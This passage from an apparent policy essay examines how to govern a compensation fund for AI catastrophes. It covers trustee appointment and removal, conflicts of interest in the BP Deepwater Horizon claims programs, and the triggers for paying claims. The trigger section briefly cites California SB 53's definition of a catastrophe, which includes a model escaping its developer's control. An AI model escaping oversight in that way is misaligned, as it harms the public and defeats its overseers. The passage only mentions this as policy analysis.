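A court could appoint all the trustees. Judges have no stake in the fund and usually have secure jobs. But they know few people who understand both insurance and AI, so they would depend on interested parties to suggest candidates. In asbestos bankruptcies, the company often proposes the representative for future claimants, even though that person will negotiate against it. A court is more useful as a backup when the usual appointers cannot agree.

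A nominating committee could instead publish a shortlist of candidates for someone else to choose from. Its members might include a retired judge, an insurance regulator and an accident investigator. In a simpler version, the states that govern the oil pollution funds nominate candidates for the funds' Audit Body. A committee makes it harder to appoint an unqualified ally, but someone must appoint its members. If the developers chose them, the committee could exclude demanding candidates before anyone voted.

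### Anthropic's trustees choose their successors

Sitting trustees can also fill vacancies. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and says the arrangements insulate them from any financial interest in the company. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and says that sitting trustees have since selected new ones in consultation with the company. It says appointees have included Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve.

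Letting trustees choose their own successors could suit a fund whose members compete, because no developer would pick a trustee after the first round. But the first round would matter a great deal, because rival developers could probably agree only on people acceptable to all of them, and those people might keep choosing successors who thought as they did. Anthropic's trustees must consult its directors and chief executive about appointments. A fund could give the claimants' representative the same right to be consulted, or give it to nobody.

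According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's trustees could at first elect one of its five directors, then two, and then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston dates their board majority to April 14, 2026, when Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

Anthropic's prospectus changed the arrangement again. The trustees will hold a single share that lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. They cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trustees elect three of the seven directors on their own. They also nominate a fourth, who completes the majority, but a committee of the board must consent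 before that director can take or lose the seat. The founders will probably control that committee, and they also have the deciding vote in elections for the other three directors.

If the trustees' three directors disagreed with the founders' three, the seventh would decide, and the founders could have blocked that person's appointment. HeadTopics summarizes news coverage, but thezvi, who read the prospectus, also notes complications with one of the trust's seats. A liability fund could have the same weakness if it gave independent trustees a majority but let the developers veto one of them.

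The rules for amending a trust can matter even more than the rules for appointing its trustees. Under the 2023 terms, a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow over time. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe that protects stockholders. Fortune (2026) called it a kill switch, and the online essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* treats it as a reason to doubt the trustees' power. By contrast, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* interprets the charter in force before the offering as letting the trust's special stock last until the trust itself decides to convert it. That would keep the stock from expiring, but would not necessarily protect it from an amendment.

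The share classes have changed since then, so the 2023 terms may no longer fully apply. Thezvi interprets the new structure as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions if the trust's stock disappeared.

Anthropic has a reasonable argument for keeping a way to override its trustees, because the arrangement was untried and five unelected people could misuse their power. In a liability fund, however, a similar power would let developers rewrite their own promise to pay. The deed could let developers propose changes for future accidents, which would take effect only if the trustees and the claimants' representative consented. No vote should change the terms for an accident that has already happened.

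### A public body appoints the audit regulator

For more than twenty years, those who fund the American audit regulator have not appointed its board. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect and discipline the firms that audit public companies. The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation, but its five members are appointed by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets. Only two members may be current or former certified public accountants.

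Most of the PCAOB's money comes from the auditors' customers, not the auditors it oversees. Public companies and securities brokers pay a compulsory fee, which Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026) puts at $306 million, out of a budget of $362.1 million. An AI fund would have a harder task, because the developers that paid for it would also be the firms it judged.

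The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 allowed the SEC to remove members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) only for good cause. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down that protection in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*. The justices assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause, and held that also protecting board members from removal left the president with too little control. Since then, the SEC has been able to dismiss board members without giving a reason.

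SEC leaders of both parties have used this power or the threat of it. In 2021, under a Democratic chair, the SEC removed the board's chair, William Duhnke. In July 2025 his successor, Erica Williams, left after the SEC's new Republican chairman, Paul Atkins, asked her to resign. Finance News Network's *SEC Appoints New Leadership to Audit Watchdog* describes her departure as a removal. Whether she resigned or was removed matters little in practice, because she had no legal protection if she refused to go.

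The SEC then announced a new chair and three other members of the PCAOB on January 30, 2026 (Newsfile, *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB*, 2026). The chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent forty years at the audit firm Ernst & Young. His term ends in 2030, and the terms of two other new members end in 2027 and 2029. Staggered terms should make a board change gradually, but the SEC filled four of the five seats at once.

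The board's priorities soon changed. Logothetis told staff to ask for public comment on a new quality standard for audit firms, including which requirements might be unnecessary, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities* (2026). In August the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026), although Congress created the board to protect investors. An AI fund that gave claimants only an internal advocate could lose that advocate just as easily, so the deed or statute should provide for their representative.

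The SEC can also influence the board through its budget, which the SEC must approve every year. For 2026, the chair's pay fell by 52 percent and the other members' by 42 percent. Atkins defends close control of the budget as a check on the board's considerable power over audit firms, and a regulator that can spend other people's money does need some supervision. But trustees who may have to rule against a politically important developer should not depend on the government for next year's salary. A fund could set their pay when they are appointed and prohibit cuts during their terms.

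### What *Trump v. Slaughter* means for a federal fund

Congress used to have another way to protect officials on at least some multi-member boards from political dismissal. Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The dismissal letters gave none of these reasons, only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

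On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), the majority held that the limits on removing FTC commissioners were unconstitutional. It overruled what remained of a 1935 precedent allowing such limits, except for the idea that the president may lack removal power over an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power."

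Chief Justice John Roberts argued that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to voters. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, called the decision "grievously wrong," as reported in Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). In a separate case, the court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook stay on the Federal Reserve's board while her challenge continued. An AI fund could not count on similar treatment, because the Federal Reserve has an unusual history and role.

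If a federal agency collected compulsory payments from developers, inspected their models and fined them, it would be exercising executive power. The president could then dismiss its members at will, even if Congress had given them fixed terms and allowed removal only for cause. Roberts's argument has some force here, because if trustees wasted the fund or ignored claimants for years, voters would want an elected official to be able to replace them. But the same power would let a president dismiss trustees for ordering a favored developer to pay.

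Members of a body that only decided compensation claims might have more protection from removal. In *Wiener v. United States* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the president could not freely remove a member of the War Claims Commission, which compensated people for certain injuries and losses in the Second World War. An AI claims tribunal would do similar work. But *Wiener* built on the precedent that the court has now largely overruled, so relying on it alone would be risky.

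A safer design would split the work between a federal agency, which could collect contributions and inspect developers, and a private trust under state law, which would hold the money and decide claims. However, courts would not treat the trust as private just because it was called that. In a 1995 case about the passenger railroad Amtrak, the Supreme Court treated a nominally private corporation as part of the government because Congress had created it for public purposes and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its board. Federal officials should therefore choose only a minority of the trustees. *Slaughter* concerns the president's removal power, so it would not apply to a fund created by a state, but the state's constitution might give its governor a similar power.

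### Terms, cause and court removal

A trustee who wants another term has a reason to please whoever grants it. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms so that their peers reevaluate them often. Those peers can end a trustee's service by declining to renew the term, without proving misconduct. That may be acceptable for a group that elects company directors, but trustees who had to hold money back for claimants ten years in the future would need longer terms, preferably without renewal.

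The number of seats and the length of terms determine how quickly an appointer can take control. Suppose a president appoints seven trustees for seven-year terms and one term ends each year. The president would fill four seats, a majority, in four years. The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve 14-year terms that expire two years apart, so a president can expect only two regular openings in four years, although resignations often add more. Anthropic also plans staggered terms for its board once most of its founders have gone. Three groups of directors would serve three-year terms, so replacing a majority would take two annual elections.

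Long terms could leave a fund stuck for years with a trustee who is dishonest, ill or never there. The deed therefore needs to list grounds for removal, such as a serious breach of duty, a hidden financial tie, repeated absence or incapacity, and to state that an unpopular decision on a claim is not one of them. "Inefficiency," one of the grounds in the FTC Act, would be too vague, since developers could use it against trustees who investigate thoroughly and claimants could use it when payments are slow. The trustee should receive written reasons and have a chance to answer them before someone outside the dispute decides.

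The Uniform Trust Code lets a court remove a trustee who has committed a serious breach of trust, or when disagreements among the trustees substantially impair their work. The court can also remove a trustee who is unfit, unwilling to serve or persistently ineffective, if that would best serve the beneficiaries. Finally, it can remove a trustee when circumstances have changed substantially or all the main beneficiaries request it, provided that a suitable replacement is available and the change serves the beneficiaries and doesn't conflict with an important purpose of the trust.

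Under the code, beneficiaries can ask a court to remove a trustee, so naming claimants as beneficiaries in the deed would let them seek the removal of a trustee who favors developers. The other trustees can also ask, as can anyone who created the trust or contributed property to it, including the developers. The developers would need to prove one of the grounds for removal, but even a weak petition could distract the trustees and delay payments. Delaware, whose law governs Anthropic's trust, has not adopted the code and has its own rules, so the rules for removal would depend on which state the founders choose.

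### Can a mixed board protect its independents?

Dividing appointments among several groups prevents any one of them from controlling the board. On a board of seven, for example, the members could choose two trustees and the claimants' representative another two, with the other three seats held by independent trustees who have no financial or professional tie to either side. If ordinary decisions take four votes, any two groups can pass one together, but no group can do so alone.

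The members' and claimants' trustees will usually disagree, but they could unite against the independents. After an accident, claimants already before the fund may want quick payments and developers may want to close the matter, so both might resent independents who insist on saving money for people who have not yet fallen ill. If four votes were enough to remove a trustee, the other two groups could dismiss all three independents one by one.

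If removal takes five votes, the trustees chosen by the members and by the claimants' representative cannot remove an independent trustee by themselves. They would need the vote of at least one of the other two independents, even if the accused trustee cannot vote. The rule protects claimants less well, because the members' two trustees and the three independents have enough votes to remove a trustee whom the claimants' representative chose. Requiring proof of cause and allowing an appeal to a court would give that trustee some protection.

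### Deadlock and vacancies

An odd number of trustees prevents most tied votes on the board, but the developers could still deadlock over whom to appoint. In the earlier example, A and D together have 50 votes, as do B and C, so neither side can reach 51. Without a rule in the deed for breaking such a deadlock, two firms could keep a seat empty for as long as they liked.

The code's default rules for filling vacancies would work badly for a large fund. A vacancy doesn't have to be filled while at least one trustee remains. When it does, the seat goes first to the person the deed designates, then to anyone all the main beneficiaries agree on, and then to a court's appointee. Thousands of claimants would never all agree, so the decision would end up in court unless the deed provided otherwise. The founders could give the usual appointers 60 days to fill a seat, and then let a named judge or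 outside institution choose from the nominating committee's shortlist.

A seat can stay empty even after someone has been appointed to fill it. The SEC announced Kyle Hauptman's appointment to the audit board in January 2026, but he did not take office until August 10 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB swears in new board member*). To avoid such gaps, a trustee whose term has ended could stay until the successor takes office, with a time limit so that the appointer cannot keep a favored trustee in place by delaying the choice of a successor.

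The deed must also set a quorum, the number of trustees who must take part for a decision to count. The National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between employers and unions, lost its quorum after President Trump dismissed a member in January 2025, and it could not decide cases for most of that year. A developer that expected to lose a large claim would have reason to want a similar delay. The trustees could reduce this danger by authorizing staff in advance to make routine payments, so that injured people kept receiving money while seats were empty.

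Vacancies can also undo the protection against removal. Suppose the deed required the votes of five sevenths of the trustees in office, rather than five votes, to remove a trustee. If two independents resigned, five trustees would remain and the threshold would fall to four, so the members' and claimants' trustees could remove the last independent. A fixed requirement of five votes would prevent that, but if the accused trustee could not vote, the other four could not remove anyone. A court would then have to decide any removal until the empty seats were filled.

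## How can the trustees be kept impartial?

Secure terms protect trustees from dismissal, but a trustee may still own shares in a developer, hope to work for one, or trust a familiar lawyer more than a stranger. Such problems are unusually well documented for the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, after which one company paid the man who decided claims against it, and a federal court had to rule on whether he was independent.

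### Four kinds of bias

Trustees may favor the developers as a group because they would discuss budgets and contributions with the developers every year but meet claimants only after an accident. The developers' contributions would also pay the trustees.

Trustees may also favor one developer because they own its shares, have old friends there or hope to work there. Owning shares in one company could make a trustee too harsh on its competitors.

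Lawyers who deal with a fund repeatedly have an advantage over people who claim once. A firm with 5,000 claims would talk to the fund's staff every week, learn what evidence they accept, and perhaps offer some of them work later. The connection is even closer in asbestos trusts, which claimants' lawyers help oversee.

Trustees may favor the government that appointed them, even if it cannot dismiss them or cut their pay. That government may also be a claimant, as France was after the *Erika* spill.

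| Safeguard | Bias it mainly limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of finances, past clients and family ties | Ties to one member, law firm or agency | Less privacy, and it depends on honest answers |
| Recusal, which means stepping aside from a decision | The same | Several recusals at once can leave the board without a quorum |
| Limits on shareholdings and later jobs | Ties to one member, or to all of them if the limits cover every developer | Deters people with experience in AI |
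| Fixed pay that doesn't depend on payouts | Favoring members as a group, or the government | No reward for working faster |
| Lawyers who do no work for members or the government | The same | Experienced firms may all have conflicts |
| Published reasons | All four | Takes time and may reveal confidential information |
| Outside audit | All four, but only afterward | Expensive, and may come too late for some claimants |

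Trustees' later employment with developers probably needs the strictest rule. Suppose a decision would cost a developer worth $500 billion about $5 billion, or 1 percent of its value. A trustee with $100,000 of its shares would lose about $1,000, and a trustee who used to be an engineer there and holds $20 million of its shares would lose about $200,000. A trustee who hopes for a job there at $1 million a year could lose more than either of them, and that hope would not appear on a disclosure form.

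The fund could bar trustees from working for any developer for two years after they leave, and pay them during that time. At $400,000 a year each, this would cost $5.6 million for a board of seven. That is little for a $50 billion fund, though some good candidates would still decline to serve. A ban on trustees owning shares in developers would need an exception for broad index funds, because most of them hold Google and Microsoft.

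Publishing reasons can be expensive too. If staff spent an hour writing up each of 100,000 claims, the work would take about 50 people a year. Trustees could instead publish full reasons when they interpret a rule, and send claimants a shorter explanation in routine cases.

### BP paid the man who judged its claims

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig killed eleven workers and began a spill that lasted about three months. Federal law required BP to set up a procedure for paying people who had lost income, and BP at first ran it through contractors. In June, after negotiations with the Obama administration, BP agreed to put $20 billion in a trust and hand most private claims to Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer who had run the federal compensation fund for victims of the September 11 attacks. His Gulf Coast Claims Facility opened on August 23.

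The White House described Feinberg as an independent administrator. But according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order and Reasons* (2011), BP selected him with the White House's approval, and neither claimants nor a court had any say. He held no government appointment. His law firm had a private contract with BP, which paid it a flat monthly fee, $850,000 according to Claims Journal's *BP Claims Fund Could Face Revamping* (2011).

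The flat fee had an important advantage: Feinberg's firm earned nothing extra by refusing claims. BP could end the contract early only for specified failures, such as a serious breach, so it could not dismiss Feinberg just for being generous. But from early 2011 the two sides had to agree on the fee every quarter, which gave Feinberg a reason to keep BP satisfied.

Other terms tied him more closely to the company. BP promised to defend his firm and cover its losses if anyone sued over the facility. The firm had to follow BP's code of conduct, obtain BP's approval before subcontracting its duties, and give BP all the information it collected from claimants, which BP could use without restriction. Claimants who wanted a final payment had to give up their rights against BP and every other company that might be liable. The court also cited news reports that BP had ordered the facility to pay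 a $10 million business claim that the facility had never reviewed.

Lawyers for the claimants asked the court to supervise what Feinberg told people. He had said publicly that claimants did not need a lawyer and would do much better to accept his offer than to sue. BP replied that Feinberg made his own decisions and did not report to the company.

Judge Carl Barbier ruled on February 2, 2011, that BP had created "a hybrid entity, rather than one that is fully independent of BP." He accepted that BP did not control Feinberg's evaluation of individual claims, but found it misleading to call the facility neutral. He ordered BP, Feinberg and the facility to:

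- stop directly contacting claimants who had lawyers;
- stop describing Feinberg or the facility as neutral or completely independent, and disclose that they were acting for BP;
- begin every communication by telling claimants that they could consult a lawyer before settling;
- stop giving legal advice, including advice not to hire a lawyer;
- explain what claimants could do if they refused a final payment, including joining the court case;
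- disclose that BP was paying for the free lawyers and community representatives who helped claimants.

The order changed what claimants were told, but the same party kept paying Feinberg. This kind of disclosure most helps claimants who can afford to refuse an offer.

### The audit checked the claims but not the rules

The Justice Department later chose the accounting firm BDO to examine the facility. Feinberg agreed that the facility would pay for the work, but the department directed the auditors, who had no direct contact with BP. BDO Consulting's *Independent Evaluation of the Gulf Coast Claims Facility* (2012) drew on interviews with more than 40 people and tests of tens of thousands of claims.

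By then the facility had paid more than $6.2 billion to over 220,000 people and businesses. The review found that the facility had underpaid or wrongly refused almost 7,300 claimants, and the facility agreed to pay or offer them more than $64 million. That averaged about $8,800 per claimant, and the total was about 1 percent of what the facility had already paid. The most common mistake, which affected 3,155 people, was using the wrong pay record to calculate lost earnings.

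The auditors found no pattern in the paid claims suggesting that the facility had broken its own rules to save money. This is good evidence against one kind of bias, but the facility had also refused about 60 percent of claimants. Some probably had no real loss from the spill, since claims arrived from all 50 states and 39 foreign countries. Others failed because of the rules on proof.

The facility automatically accepted that the spill could have harmed claimants in the most exposed places and industries. Many others had to supply a document, written at the time, that linked their loss to the spill. Only 2.8 percent of the individuals and 11.3 percent of the businesses that needed such a document could produce one. BDO did not judge whether the requirement was appropriate or whether the facility had used the correct legal test for causation.

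The audit therefore could not rule out the most worrying possibility, that BP's payments had influenced the rules themselves. Feinberg's firm had final responsibility for the rules, and staff could have applied a biased rule to every claimant in the same way. An AI fund could easily have the same problem if it required proof that only the developer held. Its auditors should examine how many plausible claims each requirement excludes, as well as whether staff follow it.

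Auditors of an AI fund would also need to look for overpayments. BDO and the facility corrected only mistakes that had hurt claimants. That was reasonable when BP could afford the overpayments, but it would be unfair to other claimants if a fund was running out of money.

### Hidden payments in the program that replaced it

In March 2012 BP and the claimants' lawyers agreed on a settlement, and a court-supervised program replaced Feinberg's facility. The two sides jointly chose its administrator, the Louisiana lawyer Patrick Juneau. The joint choice avoided the main weakness in Feinberg's appointment, but it did not prevent conflicts of interest among the staff.

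In 2013 Judge Barbier asked Louis Freeh, a former director of the FBI, to investigate a staff attorney named Lionel Sutton. In *Independent External Investigation of the Deepwater Horizon Court Supervised Settlement Program*, Freeh (2013) traced $40,640 in referral fees from AndryLerner, a law firm with hundreds of claims in the program, to Sutton. The money passed through the Las Vegas firm of one partner, Glen Lerner, and then through a company in which Lerner and Sutton both had a stake. That company also paid Sutton $10,000 a month.

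Juneau had asked Sutton about conflicts when he hired him, and Sutton had said he had none. Staff had also signed forms accepting the program's code of conduct. Freeh cleared Juneau of wrongdoing but found conflicts of interest throughout the senior staff. The chief executive of the claims office, for example, had formed a company that offered to work on an unrelated case for one of the contractors he was supervising. The official who coordinated appeals had lunch twice with AndryLerner's other partner, Jon Andry, while Andry's family firm had a $7.9 million claim under appeal.

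Freeh concluded that Sutton had helped speed up that claim. Barbier heard evidence himself and disagreed. In the District Court's *Order Concerning the Special Master’s Report of September 6, 2013* (2015), he found that staff had handled the claim properly and that the misconduct had not corrupted the evaluation of claims. He disqualified Sutton, Andry and Lerner from the program, but found too little evidence to punish another staff attorney whom Freeh had wanted to disqualify. The Fifth Circuit upheld the sanctions against Andry and Lerner in *Lake Eugenie Land & Dev. v. BP* (2016).

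A disclosure rule works only if people tell the truth or someone checks their answers. Records of database use offer one way to check. Sutton viewed pages in the claims database 496 times, and 97 of those views concerned AndryLerner's clients or the Andry family firm's own claim. A fund could use software to flag such patterns while the employee still works there. A flag would not prove misconduct, but it would give an investigator reason to ask why the employee was so interested in one firm.

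### When must an objection be raised?

BP tried to remove Juneau as administrator in 2014 because he had consulted for the state of Louisiana between the spill and his appointment. The state had its own dispute with BP, so the objection was not frivolous.

Barbier denied the motion in the District Court's *Order Denying BP’s Motion to Remove the Claims Administrator* (2014). He held that the recusal rules for judges did not apply to an administrator whom the parties had chosen under a private settlement. Juneau had also told BP and at least six of its representatives about the work before they selected him. BP's objection would have been too late even under the rules for judges. BP withdrew its appeal in March 2015, according to WLF's *In re* (2014), a case page later updated by a legal group that had supported Juneau's removal. No higher court therefore decided the question.

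A court might not hold an AI fund's trustees to the standard of impartiality it applies to judges, so the fund's deed could require a trustee to step aside whenever an informed outsider would reasonably doubt their impartiality. The deed could also have someone other than that trustee decide disputed cases. Members and claimants could have 30 days after a disclosure to object, with an exception for facts the trustee had hidden. Without a deadline, a developer could accept a trustee with a known tie and object only after losing an expensive decision.

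The deed would also need to provide substitutes for trustees who step aside. If a board of seven needed five members for a quorum, three recusals would stop it from acting. A developer could create conflicts deliberately by hiring a trustee's close relative or former firm.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

We can't tell from Feinberg's case how he would have acted if someone else had chosen and paid him. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat examined a similar question. The state required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. An auditor who reported too many violations could lose the factory's business.

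*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with a regulator and 473 factories. About half the factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had engineers repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, these auditors could also earn more by reporting accurately.

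Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. The repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. The factories they visited also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest amount compared with the differences among factories. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters.

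Some audit firms worked under both arrangements and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the old results were not simply due to unusually dishonest people. A fund that focused only on choosing trustees of good character would miss much of the problem.

The experiment is weaker evidence about trustees than about the engineers and claims assessors who would work for them, because an engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again to check the first reading, but nobody can measure whether $40,000 is fair compensation for a lost business. The researchers also introduced random assignment, central payment and checks together, so their results cannot show how well any one of these would work alone.

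Central payment would also solve less of the problem in an AI fund. It could stop a trustee from depending on one developer, as it stops an auditor from depending on one factory. But neither central payment nor random assignment can remove a bias toward the developers as a group, since all of them would contribute to the pool. The fund would still need someone outside the industry to set the trustees' pay and check their decisions.

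### Are there enough independent AI experts?

Strict conflict rules might exclude most of the people who understand advanced AI systems. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes this problem among the organizations that test AI models. Many are small and depend on payments from the companies they assess. Some of their technical staff may come from AI companies and hold shares they cannot yet sell, and others may later want jobs there.

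Sending the difficult questions to court would not avoid the shortage of experts. Participants in a 2024 panel discussion warned that judges often lack the expertise to evaluate complex AI systems (Saunders-Medina, 2025, *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence*). A judge would need advice from the same small group of experts.

The objection is strongest against a board made up entirely of AI specialists, but a fund does not need such a board. Most of the trustees' work would be managing money, weighing evidence and interpreting rules. One or two trustees with technical experience might be enough, with a panel of three to five specialists to support them after an accident. The fund could exclude anyone who is paid by a developer or owns shares in one, but accept someone who left a developer years ago and has sold their shares.

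A non-voting panel could include people whose ties would disqualify them as trustees. It would answer specific questions in writing, such as whether a model's output caused a hospital network to fail, and the trustees would decide the claim. Trustees who don't understand an answer might adopt it anyway, in which case the panel would in practice decide the claim. Publishing the panel's answers and any disagreements among its members would help, as would letting the claimants' own expert question them.

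Including specialists from rival developers might produce a fair debate about how much the fund should recover from the responsible developer, but not about whether to pay the hospital. Rivals would gain from a finding that the responsible developer had ignored a known defect, because the fund could then recover more of its payout. But every developer, including the responsible one, would save money if the hospital rather than the model were found to have caused the failure.

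The US Food and Drug Administration has long had to choose among experts with industry ties for its advisory committees. Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied the votes of committee members from 1997 to 2011 in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014). Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote in its favor. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such tendency. The study could not prove that the ties caused the votes, but it suggests that ties to a single developer deserve more concern than ties to several.

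Rotation could keep experts from becoming too close to one company. Koivula and Tlaie propose moving assessors to other work after a set period with the same developer, as Britain requires for the auditors of listed companies. The fund would lose some knowledge of that developer's systems with each change. Because there are only a handful of developers, experts would also soon be inspecting a direct competitor of the last company they had studied, so the fund would need strict confidentiality rules.

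The shortage is also partly due to a lack of money. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million per company, to a common assessment fund that would choose and pay the assessors. If five companies paid an average of $30 million, they would raise $150 million a year, enough for 150 experts at $1 million each, including computing and support. Some could build careers outside the developers before an accident occurred, but they would still depend on the industry's money.

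### Who checks the trustees?

The trustees should not choose their own auditor. The Justice Department's role in the Gulf audit is a useful precedent, especially because the facility paid for the audit without controlling it. An AI fund could let a court or an insurance regulator choose the auditor, and could change firms every few years.

BDO recommended that future claims facilities have a team, separate from claims processing, to look for errors and suggest improvements. Such a team could decide a random sample of claims again without seeing the original result, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat. If it rechecked 500 of 10,000 refusals and disagreed with 10 percent of them, the rate for all 10,000 would probably be between 7 and 13 percent, precise enough to reveal a serious problem. But if only 20 of the 500 involved one small developer, the sample would reveal little about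 whether the trustees favored that developer.

Two reviewers could disagree about a close claim without either being mistaken, so the team would have to check whether the disagreements mostly favored the same side. If the second reviewers wanted to pay much more often than the first, the trustees should have to explain why.

Staff also need a safe way to report a trustee. Koivula and Tlaie recommend a protected channel for assessors to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. In the Gulf program, Juneau could take the allegation against Sutton to a judge who was already supervising the settlement. A private fund might have no such judge, so its deed should name an outside investigator with access to emails, payment records and the claims database.

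An investigation can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Freeh began his work in July 2013, but Barbier did not lift the hold on the Andry family firm's $7.9 million claim until the court issued its final order in February 2015. He had found no evidence of fraud in the claim. An investigator for an AI fund should be able to freeze a suspicious claim, but should have to justify the freeze to a court every few months.

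## How should claims be decided and paid?

Injured people can receive little, even from impartial trustees, if the fund's rules require evidence that nobody has or let the first claimants take most of the money. A claimant has to wait until the fund's trigger is met, file a claim, prove what caused the harm and have the loss valued. Someone must then decide how much of that value the fund can afford to pay, hear any appeal, and try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

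### What opens the fund?

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), comes closest to an official definition of an AI catastrophe. The law covers the risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. An earlier version of the bill set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

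SB 53 uses this definition to decide what developers must plan for and report, but does not provide compensation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, Anthropic's proposed federal bill has a similar threshold but would use it to let the government block a model's release.

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes their models cause. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, published the bill in July 2026. An event would qualify as a catastrophe if it disrupted critical infrastructure or caused at least a set number of deaths or injuries or a set amount of property damage.

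Trout (2024) proposes a wider trigger in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. His "Critical AI Occurrence" would include events that easily could have caused a catastrophe but didn't. A near miss leaves nobody to compensate, so a fund could use it to start an inspection but not to pay claims.

| | SB 53 | Future of Life Institute | Trout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | 100 dead, or 500 with substantial injury or illness | No fixed number |
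| Property damage | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | A monetary threshold is one option |
| Period | One incident | One event or any 12 months; always 12 months for property | One event, including a near miss |
| Consequence | Planning and reporting | Strict liability | Strict liability up to a cap, with compulsory insurance |

The period over which deaths are counted can matter more than the number required. Suppose a medical chatbot gives fatal advice to ten people a month. The deaths would reach the model bill's threshold after ten months but would never reach California's, because they occur in separate incidents. A fund should count harm over a year, because the same defect can injure people one at a time. The first families would then have to wait for the hundredth death, so the trustees would need the power to make emergency payments before then.

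Any threshold also creates a large difference in coverage between accidents of nearly equal size. Under a $1 billion trigger, victims of an accident that did $990 million of damage would get nothing from the fund, while victims of a slightly larger one could claim for all their losses. This is defensible when the developer can pay the $990 million itself. But a $300 million accident might bankrupt a small developer, so the fund should also pay out when a member cannot pay its victims.

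Neither California's definition nor the model bill clearly covers lost income. A cyberattack that closed thousands of shops for a week could cost them billions in sales without damaging property, though it might count as a disruption of critical infrastructure under the bill. The fund's founders would have to decide in advance whether such losses count toward the trigger and whether the fund pays for them.

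### When several models may be to blame

A claimant in an American civil court usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. This is difficult when several companies contributed to an AI system. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's free model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, patients have a clearer case against the company that deployed it than against the foreign developer.

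A pool that covers several developers can solve part of this problem. Suppose a thief uses an AI agent to empty someone's bank account, and investigators estimate a 40 percent chance that the agent ran on developer A's model, a 40 percent chance that it ran on B's and a 20 percent chance that it ran on C's. Under the usual rule, the victim would lose a lawsuit against any one of them. If all three are members, the fund can pay without knowing which model the thief used, and the members can share the cost in those proportions. California's supreme court took a similar approach in 1980, when it let women harmed by the drug DES recover from its manufacturers according to market share, because few of the women could identify whose pills their mothers had taken.

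Under the model bill, by contrast, a claimant could collect the full amount from any frontier developer in the chain that produced the AI model, and the developers would then divide the cost according to how much each had contributed to the harm. Companies and people who only use a model would not be liable under the bill, though other laws would still apply to them. A developer that released a model's weights, the files that let others run and modify it, would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes.

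Sometimes it is unclear whether any AI system caused an injury. Suppose 1,000 hospital patients get worse after an AI system fails, and experts conclude that the failure harmed 300 of them but cannot tell which. Each patient's loss is $100,000, so the failure did $30 million of damage.

- If claimants must show that the failure more likely than not caused their injury, each has only a 30 percent chance of being right, and the fund pays nothing.
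- If the fund presumes that the failure caused every injury, it pays $100 million, most of it to people the failure did not harm.
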